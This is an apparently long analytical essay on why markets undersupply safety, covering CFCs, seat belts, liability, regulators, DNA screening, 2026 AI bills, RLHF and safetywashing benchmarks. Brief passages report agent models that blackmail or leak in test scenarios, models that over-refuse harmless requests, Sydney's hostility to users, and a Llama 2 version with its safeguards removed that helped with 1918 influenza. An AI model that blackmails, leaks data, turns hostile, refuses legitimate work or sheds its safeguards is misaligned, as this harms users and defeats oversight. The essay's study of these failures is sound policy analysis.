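Chemistry World's *Which chemist's work has touched the most lives?* recounts that dangerous early coolants besides ammonia included methyl chloride and sulphur dioxide, which are toxic, and butane, which burns. Some makers mixed a foul-smelling compound into methyl chloride so that people could detect leaks, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. General Motors, which owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, asked Thomas Midgley to find a better gas. In 1930 he announced Freon, the first chlorofluorocarbon, or CFC. It wasn't toxic, and Salem Press credits CFCs with making refrigerators more appealing to buyers. About 35 million American households had a refrigerator by 1950.

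CFC refrigerants didn't poison households, and for decades nobody knew that they did any harm. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs drifted up to the stratosphere and released chlorine, which destroyed the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. If they were right, the harm was global, slow and invisible, and fell mostly on people other than the buyer. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont responded. The company had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. It also helped pay for research, asked for a delay of two or three years, and warned that CFC industries employed more than 200,000 Americans.

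In 1975, before any federal ban, Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols. Other consumer companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Nielsen's list would not lead us to expect this, since buyers and the firms that served them were reacting to a harm with nearly every feature that should have made a market ignore it. One likely reason is that scientists and journalists had told people exactly which product to avoid, and New York State required a label on it. Aerosols were also easy to avoid, since households could buy products such as furniture polish in a tin.

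CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators. By the late 1970s DuPont's chemists had identified several possible substitutes, but all were too toxic or too expensive, and customers wouldn't pay more while CFCs were still on sale. The science also seemed less alarming for a time, as the National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of eventual ozone loss in the early 1980s from well over 10 percent to between 2 and 4 percent. DuPont stopped funding its research on alternatives.

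The extra cost to a household might have been small. Maxwell and Briscoe report that producers expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of CFCs, but that refrigerant was only a small part of the cost of a new refrigerator. If the refrigerant in a $500 refrigerator cost $2, paying ten times as much for it would add only $18. But a manufacturer that switched alone would be selling a more expensive refrigerator that worked no better for its owner.

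In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Nobody had expected so large or so fast a loss, and the word "hole" alarmed the public more than a declining average had. In 1986 DuPont's scientists calculated that growing CFC production would deplete ozone significantly. That September DuPont supported an international limit on emissions, while maintaining that current levels posed no immediate hazard. In its position statement, the company also conceded that "neither the market-place nor regulatory policy" had given it the incentives to bring substitutes to market. With such incentives, it expected to sell them in volume within about five years.

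Nielsen credits DuPont with foresight because it had begun looking for substitutes more than a decade before. The company deserves somewhat less credit, since it dropped the work when the threat of regulation faded. Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on profit. CFCs had become a barely profitable commodity, while the substitutes would be specialty chemicals with high margins and few competitors. But customers would buy them only if governments restricted the cheaper CFCs. *Du Pont*, a campaigners' case study, accuses the industry of always having planned to control the replacement market. That is hard to believe, given that DuPont abandoned its research. It seems more likely that DuPont saw its chance in 1986, when strict regulation had begun to seem inevitable anyway.

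The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to halve CFC production by 2000. DuPont, which had wanted a slower transition than American regulators did, supported the treaty and announced in March 1988 that it would phase out CFCs. An INSEAD teaching case (2026) examines why DuPont didn't act in the early 1970s. A large part of the answer must be that it had no customers for an alternative. After the treaty, The Scientist's *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?* described a race among large and small firms to replace CFCs. Researchers at Petroferm, a small Florida company, had mostly worked on petroleum but were making a solvent that they hoped would help the ozone layer and earn a profit.

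The treaty has since ended 99 percent of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). Many of the replacements are hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed to phase them down as well.

Nielsen thinks successes of this kind follow a general pattern, in which people respond better to threats they expect to be worse. The alarm over the ozone hole fits this pattern, but a simpler explanation could also account for the success, which is that DuPont, the largest producer, stood to gain. Nielsen himself wonders whether every country would have ratified the treaty if DuPont had fought it.

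### Seat belts

Nielsen gives seat belts as an example of non-market safety, writing that many car companies opposed seat-belt laws for a long time. That opposition is weaker evidence for his point than it looks, because a company can oppose a law and still be glad to sell belts to customers who ask for them. A law that makes every company fit belts also doesn't put one at a disadvantage against another. The opposition suggests only that car companies expected the law to cost them more than it brought in.

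The seat belt example is still useful because a belt usually protects the person who bought the car. Suppose a belt costs $20 to fit and reduces the buyer's risk of death by an amount worth $200. If buyers don't expect to crash, they may pay only $5 more for the car, and a maker who adds the belt loses $15. Buyers bear nearly all the harm, so in the earlier model's terms, the felt share is low only because they overlook the risk.

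Safety later became a selling point, and carmakers now advertise their crash-test results. Perhaps the laws taught people to expect protection, or published tests let them compare cars. Tastes may also have been changing anyway, in which case the laws only sped up the change. The order of events isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. But seat belts do much the same job as they always did, so safety must have become a selling point mainly because of something other than changes to the belts themselves.

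### A boundary that moves

Nielsen's definition depends on the phrase "short-term", but he doesn't say how short that is. Suppose a safeguard costs a firm $100 now and will save it $200 in lost business later. A firm that wants a 10 percent annual return will pay for the safeguard if the saving comes within about seven years. A firm that accepts 3 percent will pay even if the saving takes 23 years. Whether the safeguard counts as market-supplied or non-market safety would then depend on how long the firm is willing to wait.

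Markets fail to supply some safety because the reward comes too late, and some because the people who benefit never become paying customers. Planning further ahead helps only with the first problem. In 1980, for example, a firm could have looked 50 years ahead and still seen no profit in a safer but more expensive refrigerant, unless it also expected governments to restrict the cheap one.

The boundary also moves when laws or public opinion change. DuPont's substitutes went from a hopeless product to a promising one in about six years, mainly because the company's expectations about regulation changed. Nielsen observes in his notes on differential technological development that public sentiment can radically change a technology's commercial potential. CFC aerosols, for example, lost much of theirs within a year or so.

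Non-market safety seems to be a useful category even though its boundary moves. Nielsen had a similar concern about differential technological development, since people would have to keep reassessing which technologies counted as protective, and he reached no firm conclusion. But some categories need to be revised to stay useful. Biologists, for example, move species on and off the list of endangered animals. Nielsen hopes that changes to markets will lead firms to supply much of the safety they now leave out, and the category would have to shrink to reflect that.

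If "non-market" comes to mean whatever safety firms failed to provide, then the claim that markets undersupply it is true by definition. Anyone using the term can avoid this by specifying the time horizon, the laws in force and what buyers know before looking at how firms behaved. For example, one could claim that under the laws of 1980, no firm could have profited from ozone-safe refrigerants over any horizon. Finding a company that sold them at a profit without expecting new rules would refute this claim, while DuPont's decision to abandon its research counts in favour of it.

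## Taxes, liability and public action to raise the supply

DuPont found customers for ozone-safe refrigerants only after governments restricted the cheaper ones that damaged the ozone layer. Governments can also make safety profitable by taxing harm, letting victims sue, or requiring firms to hire someone to check their work. They can buy safety themselves when these measures are not enough.

### Taxing harm

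A corrective tax, or Pigouvian tax, charges a firm for the harm it does to other people. In the earlier model, a firm paid for only a fraction λ of its product's expected harm. A tax of 1 − λ on each dollar of remaining harm makes it pay for the rest. If buyers feel a quarter of the harm from the product that would do $400 of harm without any safety spending, an untaxed firm spends $9 on safety and leaves $40 of harm. With a tax of 75 cents per dollar of harm, it spends $19 and leaves $20, as it would if buyers felt all of the harm.

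The firm would then pay $15 in tax on each unit. A flat $15 charge per unit would bring in the same amount, but the firm could not lower its tax by making the product safer. Officials therefore have to measure the harm, or something closely tied to it, and put a price on it.

Carbon dioxide is fairly easy to measure, because burning a given amount of fuel releases a known amount of gas, but setting a price on it is much harder. Nielsen reports that the US government estimated the damage from one tonne at roughly $50 under Obama, less than $10 under Trump and over $200 under Biden. He finds the fourfold gap between the two Democrats even more striking than the gap between the parties.

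Newer research explains some of the rise under Biden, but much of the spread came from choices that no measurement could settle. Officials in Trump's first term counted only damage inside the United States. Administrations also discounted future damage at different rates. $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as $1.15 today at 7 percent a year, $52 at 3 percent, and $138 at 2 percent.

A badly estimated tax can still be better than none. Suppose officials price the harm in the example at a quarter of its true value. The firm then spends about $12 on safeguards and leaves $30 of harm, for a total cost to society of $42, compared with $49 without the tax. The correct tax would bring the total down to $39. If officials overestimate the harm fourfold, the total is $46, still slightly less than with no tax. Other formulas would give different numbers, but the first safeguards a firm buys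 usually prevent the most harm per dollar, and even a low tax makes those worth buying.

Nielsen would like people to work on a danger tax for AI, although he expects it to be much harder to set than a carbon tax because a system may look harmless and still have dangerous abilities, just as the physics of 1901 to 1932 looked beneficial before it led to nuclear weapons. For a system that could wipe out humanity, the right tax would be essentially unlimited, in effect a ban. The tax would also fall on people who use AI well, but Nielsen replies that the money they spend on AI helps fund later, more dangerous systems.

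He suggests starting with narrow taxes, for example on security vulnerabilities, which can at least be counted. But a firm taxed on each flaw it reports has a reason to search less, so someone other than the firm would have to count them.

### Letting victims sue

Liability law also makes firms pay for harm, but a court sets the amount after the harm occurs, when people know much more about what happened. Liability works only if victims can find out who harmed them, prove it, and collect damages.

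Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses what happens when a firm can't pay for all the harm it causes. A firm can't lose more than it owns, so it has little reason to care how far the damage exceeds that. Suppose a firm with $1 billion in assets runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the firm expects to lose only $1 million. A safeguard that costs $10 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm but save the firm only $500,000, so the firm won't buy it.

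One remedy is to require the firm to carry insurance. If the law required $50 billion of cover, the premium would have to be at least $50 million a year. An insurer could lower the premium by $25 million for a firm that installed the safeguard, and the firm would gain by installing it. But this works only if the insurer can tell which firms are careful. If it can't, it charges them all the same premium, and insurance makes the problem worse, because a careless firm no longer risks even its own $1 billion.

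Insurers can run out of money too. Under the Price-Anderson Act, American nuclear operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a large accident at any reactor. The fund gives each operator a reason to care how well the others run their plants, but the law caps their total liability.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a different remedy, in which courts add punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could have been catastrophic. If a system does $10 million of damage, and experts judge that one in 1,000 such incidents would become a trillion-dollar disaster, the court could award the $10 million plus $1 billion for the risk. A large firm could pay that award, even though few firms could pay for the disaster itself.

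This is a clever way around the judgment-proof problem, and it would work even for a catastrophe that left nobody to sue. But it depends on near misses, and some disasters may come without them. Jurors would also have to estimate the same obscure probability that makes a danger tax hard to set. And a firm facing a billion-dollar penalty for a near miss would have a strong reason to hide it, so the proposal probably also needs mandatory incident reporting.

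In October 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This would help victims who have trouble bringing a case, but it would not by itself solve the problem of developers that couldn't pay damages.

### Private regulators with a licence

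Governments often lack the staff and speed to inspect a new technology. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that the government set the level of safety it wants and license private regulators to achieve it. Every AI developer would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that did poor work.

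A developer may hire the most lenient regulator. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the agencies gave high ratings to many securities that later failed. The threat of losing their licence is supposed to deter regulators from being too lenient, but it works only if the government can tell good regulators from bad ones.

That is difficult when disasters are rare. Imagine two regulators that each oversee five developers for four years. Each developer has a 1-in-50 chance of a catastrophe per year under the careless regulator and a 1-in-500 chance under the careful one. Even the careless regulator has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no catastrophes in that time. The government would have to judge regulators by smaller incidents or inspect their methods, and inspecting methods requires some of the expertise that it hoped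 to do without.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model, welcomed the FRONTIER Act in July as a competitive market of verifiers answerable for real-world outcomes. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, is less hopeful. She argued that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", a remark repeated in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A paper she co-wrote also warns that companies may capture their auditors, and that the rules may become "regulatory moats" protecting established firms from newcomers.

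### Paying for safety directly

Some safety work is worth little to any one firm, no matter how the law treats harm. Research on how to test AI systems, for example, helps every developer, including those that don't pay for it. A government can fund such work. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would have authorised $100 million a year for three years for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates AI systems, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It also included plans for shared facilities where public and private laboratories could test systems together. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. The sponsors later split the draft into 11 bills. By mid-September several had cleared a committee but none had reached the House floor, as Saxena (2026) reported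 in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

In his notes on differential technological development, Nielsen suggests using corrective taxes to fund protective technology, much as a carbon tax could pay for removing carbon. He also lists dominant assurance contracts, which could help when no government can tax everyone who benefits. Suppose a telescope that looks for dangerous asteroids costs $100 million and is worth $20 million to each of ten countries. An organiser asks each to pledge $10 million and builds the telescope only if all ten sign. If any country refuses, the organiser pays each signatory $1 million. Each country is therefore better off signing, since it gains $10 million if all the others sign and $1 million if any of them refuses.

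But the organiser has to know what the telescope is worth to each country. A country that values it at only $5 million may refuse, and the organiser would then owe the other nine $1 million each.

Public funding can also increase danger unintentionally. Nielsen repeats a warning from the biologist Kevin Esvelt about well-meaning researchers at one agency who look for animal viruses that could start pandemics, publish their genomes, and rank them by threat. Both vaccine makers and attackers could use the list.

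### Screening orders for DNA

An industry may also set its own safety standards, and DNA synthesis is a useful test of how much safety this can provide. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium compare orders with their database of pathogens, check their customers, and keep records of the orders and screening results for at least eight years.

As of late 2024, Nielsen thought this screening was rudimentary and easy to evade. A newly designed pathogen might not resemble anything in the database. He sees screening as a contest in which defenders have to learn faster than attackers. Small, fairly harmless attempts at misuse might help by keeping screeners alert.

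Nielsen also found synthetic biology surprisingly free of legal regulation, although many countries regulate what people do with the results. The US government has mostly relied on guidance and on its power as a customer. A 2024 White House framework directed federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders, and a May 2025 executive order directed officials to revise or replace the framework. Neither measure required all makers of synthetic DNA to screen orders.

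Using the government's money in this way turns non-market safety into market safety, because a supplier that refused to screen would lose much of its university business. It does much less to stop a determined attacker, who doesn't need a federal grant and can go to a supplier with only private customers. A law covering every supplier would close that gap at home, but not abroad. It also might not cover small groups that built their own synthesis machines. Because of that possibility, Nielsen favours several layers of defence, including monitoring the environment for pathogens.

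### Surveillance and the power of the watcher

Nielsen points out that eight years of the consortium's order records could reveal a great deal about customers' research plans, and that its standards don't require members to encrypt the records or ever delete them. Cryptography could help. SecureDNA, a research collaboration, has built a prototype that screens an encrypted version of the sequence, so the screening service never learns what the customer ordered. The list of dangerous sequences can stay secret too. Another proposal would keep an encrypted record of each order and give the key to an independent authority. If a new pandemic began, the authority could check whether anyone had ordered the pathogen's DNA.

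Nielsen calls the general aim "provably beneficial surveillance", meaning monitoring and policing that could prevent catastrophic threats while preserving or strengthening liberal values. He would build on warrants, due process and the separation of powers, and give institutions reasons to expose each other's abuses.

Many people reply that surveillance on this scale always leads to tyranny, because those who watch gain power over those they watch. Nielsen answers that provably beneficial surveillance avoids this by definition. That is correct, but a definition can't show that any real system would meet it. Cryptography can prove that a screening service never saw an order, but not that the person with the key will open records only for good reasons. Nielsen also notes that someone with a gun can force that person to hand over the key.

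The objection is weaker against DNA screening, which covers one kind of purchase, than against a system meant to catch any recipe for ruin. The broader system would have to watch much more of people's lives, and officials might not understand what they saw. Nielsen imagines that a nineteenth-century officer observing the Manhattan Project would see people processing uranium on an enormous scale and have no idea why. The system would also raise many false alarms. If 1,000 of the world's eight billion people were planning a catastrophe, and the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000, the police would have 800,000 innocent suspects.

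Bostrom's 2002 paper listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, but Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Nielsen calls his own proposal a last resort and fears that, under existing forms of government, it could be as bad as the danger it is meant to prevent.

### The American bills of 2026

In late 2026 members of Congress were considering several of these instruments for AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as they stood on 4 December, when none was law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

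| Proposal | Main instruments | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verifiers; no binding federal safety standards | Revised by Trahan; July version went to a House committee |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release; independent verifiers | New Senate bill from Adam Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies; binding standards; liability to third parties | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

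The FRONTIER Act is closest to Hadfield and Clark's idea. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* explains that the July version sorted developers by size. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish information about it and report incidents. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety plan and undergo an annual independent audit. The bill addressed catastrophic risk, which *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A developer could therefore meet the standard even if its model caused many smaller harms.

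The SAFE AI Act draft relies less on private firms. Government staff would test models before a company used them, even internally. Developers could not choose their own examiners, but the government would have to recruit enough experts. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, and would allow limits on the pace of development. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three, but worry that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

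Some requirements may take effect sooner by other routes. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Tam writes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. None of the three federal proposals would override stronger state laws, although the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden some.

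As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the three includes a tax on danger. Legislators may dislike taxes, but they would also have struggled to determine the right rate.

### Too much safety

Governments can overuse any of these instruments. Productivity growth slowed in much of the world from about 1970, which the economist Tyler Cowen named the Great Stagnation. Nielsen thinks it plausible that this was partly a "Great Realignment", in which societies gave up some growth in exchange for safety. Companies introduced leaded petrol, asbestos, DDT and CFCs with little oversight, whereas many new products now have to pass demanding reviews by bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration. Nielsen doesn't claim that societies gave up too much growth.

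Works in Progress' *Anti-Growth Safetyism* argues that many technologies, including nuclear power, are stuck in the 1970s because of safety barriers that are almost impossible to overcome.

The economist Robert Gordon's rival explanation, as Cowen (2019) summarises it, is that the inventions of industrialisation brought unique benefits and later ones could never be as important. People could introduce refrigeration or the internal combustion engine only once. Gordon also observed, in a passage quoted by Roots of Progress, that advances since 1970 have mostly been in entertainment, communications and information, while progress slowed in food, clothing, shelter, transport and health.

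That pattern partly fits both explanations. Governments regulate aircraft and drugs much more heavily than software, so safety rules could have pushed inventors towards computers. But progress in clothing also slowed, and safety rules can hardly have prevented many inventions there. Safety institutions may explain part of the slowdown, but probably not most of it.

Even if safety rules did slow growth, that wouldn't show that societies had bought too much safety. If the rules reduced growth by 0.1 percentage points a year, incomes after 50 years would be about 5 percent lower than without them. Many people might gladly give up that much income to avoid lead poisoning and asbestos disease, and growth statistics mostly leave out such health benefits.

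Nuclear power is a stronger example of an over-supply of safety. Nielsen notes that its opponents delayed some kinds of reactor by making them expensive to develop, without a direct ban. Where utilities burned coal instead, people breathed dirtier air, so the extra caution may have caused deaths.

Regulators' incentives also make this mistake likely. Officials hear from far more victims when they approve a harmful drug than when they delay a useful one, because most of the people the useful drug would have saved never learn that it could have helped them. A society can therefore be too cautious about new medicines while still letting some companies make DNA without screening the orders.

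## Safety work that also advances capabilities

Safety work can increase total danger if it helps sell the product, even when it works as intended. CFCs ended the risk of poisoning from leaking refrigerators, which made refrigerators more appealing, and each extra refrigerator added to a danger that nobody had yet noticed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million households each own a refrigerator that does 10 units of visible harm and 2 units of hidden harm, or 12 million units in all. A new coolant cuts the visible harm to 1. Each refrigerator now does a quarter as much harm as before, but if five million households buy one, the total rises to 15 million. It falls only if fewer than four million do. (The extra households also get fresh food, so a higher total doesn't prove that the coolant was a mistake.)

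Nielsen makes a similar argument about AI. Companies train their systems to be helpful and inoffensive, which attracts customers and reassures governments and journalists. The resulting revenue and investment pay for more capable systems. Customers won't be able to see some of the dangers in those systems, so market pressure does little to reduce them. Nielsen concludes that technical alignment alone is likely to accelerate the problems it is meant to solve. He thinks it will help only if protection in the rest of society advances roughly as fast.

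### Safer cars and faster driving

Economists have studied a related problem called risk compensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Sam Peltzman used trends from before the American safety rules of the 1960s to estimate what the road death rate would have been without them. The actual rate was no lower. He argued that drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, and that the rules therefore saved some people inside cars but caused more pedestrian deaths.

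Suppose a device cuts a driver's chance of dying in any given crash by 30 percent, and drivers speed up enough to have 10 percent more crashes. Driver deaths still fall by 23 percent, but pedestrian deaths rise by 10 percent because the device doesn't protect pedestrians. Crashes would have to rise by 43 percent to cancel the drivers' gain.

Later evidence is more favorable to safety devices. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Einav (2003) compared belt use and deaths across American states and found that belts reduced total traffic deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive less carefully. The evidence on anti-lock brakes fits Peltzman's idea better. In a Munich trial that Aschenbrenner and Biehl described in 1994, taxis with anti-lock brakes had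 about as many accidents as taxis without them.

One plausible reason for the difference is that drivers notice better brakes every time they use them, but don't notice a seat belt's protection until a crash. If so, people are most likely to offset a safety improvement by taking more risks when it also lets them do more. The training that goes into commercial AI products is more like better brakes, because users notice the improvement in every conversation. With AI, though, the larger worry is how companies will respond to the extra demand this creates.

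### Training from human feedback

In AI, the debate over safety work that also advances capabilities has mostly concerned reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Researchers worried about dangerous AI did much of the early work on RLHF, and the method later helped turn language models into popular assistants.

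In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He argued that researchers can't learn much about how a basic solution fails until someone has built it, and that more ambitious proposals, such as using AI to help people judge AI, need the same components as RLHF. He also thought RLHF mattered little to revenue at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. His rough guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

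A critic in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found this baffling so soon after the success of ChatGPT, which the critic thought differed from earlier models mainly in its use of RLHF. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that this effect came more from a simple chat window that anyone could use, and from the public's surprise at how good the models had already become. He thought another release would soon have caused the same surprise.

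The gap between Christiano and the critic narrowed once they compared definitions. The critic counted total AI investment in 2023, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of only 2 to 5 percent. Christiano then estimated that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

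If advanced AI was ten years away in 2023, these estimates amount to 0.2 to 3 percent of the remaining time. That seems a small loss if the method made real progress on safety, but a large one if it mostly made chatbots nicer to use. The critic also worried that ChatGPT had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race, and counting the weeks lost measures only part of that harm.

Soon afterwards Microsoft released Sydney, a chatbot in its search engine Bing that was openly hostile to some users. The critic believed that Microsoft had trained it with the next best method after RLHF, and called the result "economically unviable". If the critic was right, RLHF was worth much more commercially than Christiano had thought. But the critic relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney. The example also supports both sides, because Sydney's bad behaviour made it hard to sell. If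 RLHF prevented such behaviour in ChatGPT, it made the product both safer and more profitable.

By December 2024, Nielsen counted RLHF among methods that are perhaps necessary for long-run safety but also speed up less visible dangers. That leaves open whether the safety benefit outweighs the added danger.

### A rule for mixed projects

Suppose a project adds *a* units of safety and *b* units of capability, and each unit of capability requires *r* units of safety to keep danger from rising. The project helps only if *a* is greater than *r* × *b*. If *a* is 3 and *r* is 2, the project has a net gain of 1 when *b* is 1 and a net loss of 1 when *b* is 2. Nobody can measure these quantities, but this rule helps to sort good arguments from bad ones.

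People often defend a project by saying that someone else would have done it anyway. If that is 80 percent true, the net loss of 1 shrinks to 0.2, but it doesn't become a gain, because the project's credit for safety shrinks as much as its blame for capability. A better defence is that others would have supplied the capability but not the safety. If other methods would have supplied three-quarters of the capability and none of the safety, b falls from 2 to 0.5, and the project gives a net gain of 2. Christiano's claim that imitation was nearly as good commercially is a defence of this kind, provided that imitation would have taught researchers less about safety.

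Safety may also be easier to remove than capability. Nielsen describes an event at which Kevin Esvelt's group asked participants to get an AI model's help in obtaining and releasing the 1918 influenza virus. The standard version of Llama 2, which anyone could download, usually refused. A version retrained to remove its safeguards gave some participants nearly all the key information. The participants could have found it elsewhere, though perhaps more slowly. Under the rule, if users can remove half of a project's safety, a falls from 3 to 1.5. If b stays at 1, the project goes from a gain of 1 to a loss of 0.5.

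The value of r probably changes too. If weak systems need only one unit of safety per unit of capability, the project with a = 3 and b = 2 gives a gain of 1. The same work could therefore be worth doing on weak systems but harmful on strong ones.

People also disagree about what counts as safety. Nielsen has heard some well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces "obviously" defensive, because they might help humans keep up with machines, and others call them "obviously" offensive, because companies or governments might use them to control people. In 2002 Bostrom recommended developing superintelligence early, partly because it could help defend against dangerous nanotechnology. Someone who agreed would count much of today's capability research as safety work.

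### Do safety scores follow capability?

Researchers can check whether more capable models automatically score better on a safety benchmark. If they do, a company can build a bigger model and present its higher score as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) named this practice and tested how many safety benchmarks allow it.

They calculated a capability score from the results of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning, weighting the tests to best capture the differences between models. This single score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means they are exactly reversed.

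| What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knows everyday ethical norms | 0.82 |
| Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Gives good answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| Resists human-written attempts to bypass its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with each other at about 0.68 on average. By that standard, several safety benchmarks were hard to distinguish from capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied correlated strongly with capability.

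One of their examples is the Brier score, a reasonable measure of calibration that can mislead because it also rewards accuracy. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 percent of the time when it reports 70 percent confidence. The Brier score, which researchers often use to measure this, is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. Suppose one model is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time, and another is always 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. The second model scores better only because it is right more often. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

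These correlations indicate how much a safety score would probably rise without any safety work. They are not estimates of a and b, and they provide little evidence of how much safety work raises capability. Ren and colleagues advise researchers to concentrate on problems that will remain as models grow. That is sensible for long-term research, but a fault that will be gone in the next model can still hurt people who use the current one.

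The weapons result is nearly true by definition, since a model that knows more biology usually knows more about pathogens. It still matters because a user can do more harm with such a model. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) likewise points out that people might reasonably judge OpenAI's GPT-5 less safe than its GPT-2, which was too weak to help anyone design a weapon.

Newer studies support the view that safety scores measure several different things. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to rankings on capability tests than to each other. More capable models tended to do worse on the tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour.

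One popular test of bias describes a man and a woman who go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose the man because of prejudice or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on this test correlates more closely with reasoning scores than with scores on other bias tests. Companies often report no other bias test for a new model, so better reasoning alone could be mistaken for less prejudice.

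Refusing dangerous requests was an exception because it overlapped little with capability. Models that refused more dangerous requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, which annoys customers. This kind of safety may make a product less attractive, so it is less likely to speed up development, but companies also have less reason to supply it.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 that can act as agents, using tools and carrying out tasks. Models with more general knowledge completed more tasks (correlation 0.60). But they were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44), and barely more likely to resist attempts to bypass their safeguards. The blackmail and leaks correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers added more models, so the apparent harm from capability may partly reflect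 which models they had chosen.

A more robust result is that models with similar knowledge differed in safety depending on who had made them. This suggests that developers have some control over safety apart from capability, though it can't show which decisions caused the difference. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, gives more direct evidence. It reports that training aimed specifically at safety reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general improvements in capability would predict. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test based on human rights, moving from one Claude model to a more capable one raised the capability score by 0.71 and slightly lowered the score for avoiding harm.

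So developers can't count on greater capability to improve safety, and some safety work seems to have a large *a* and a small *b*. Whether anyone pays for that work is a separate problem.

### Who gets hired

Nielsen gives an example of how companies can shape the field without anyone being dishonest. Suppose 10,000 people work sincerely on AI safety, and 1,000 of them happen to work on things that suit companies. If the companies hire 300 people, they will choose them from the 1,000. If they ignored what people worked on, only about 30 of the 300 would come from that group.

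Nobody in this example changes their mind for money. The 300 believed in their work before anyone offered them a job, and they may be excellent at it. But they now have salaries, computing power and colleagues who agree with them, while many of the other 9,000 struggle for funding and do their research in their spare time. Newcomers can see where the jobs are. If 1,000 more people join the field and all sincerely choose subjects that suit companies, the share of such work rises from 10 percent to about 18 percent.

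The example assumes that companies hire only for work that suits them commercially, which is too strict. A company may also hire someone to study a distant danger because its founders care about it, or because it wants to look responsible. Nielsen would reply that growth determines which companies and departments last. He expects companies to support safety work that helps them grow and to suppress work that hinders growth, whatever their chief executives intend.

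Agreement among company researchers is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. If 290 of the 300 say that technical work on models is the most important kind of safety research, they may be right, but the companies hired them partly because they do that work.

### Research that needs powerful models

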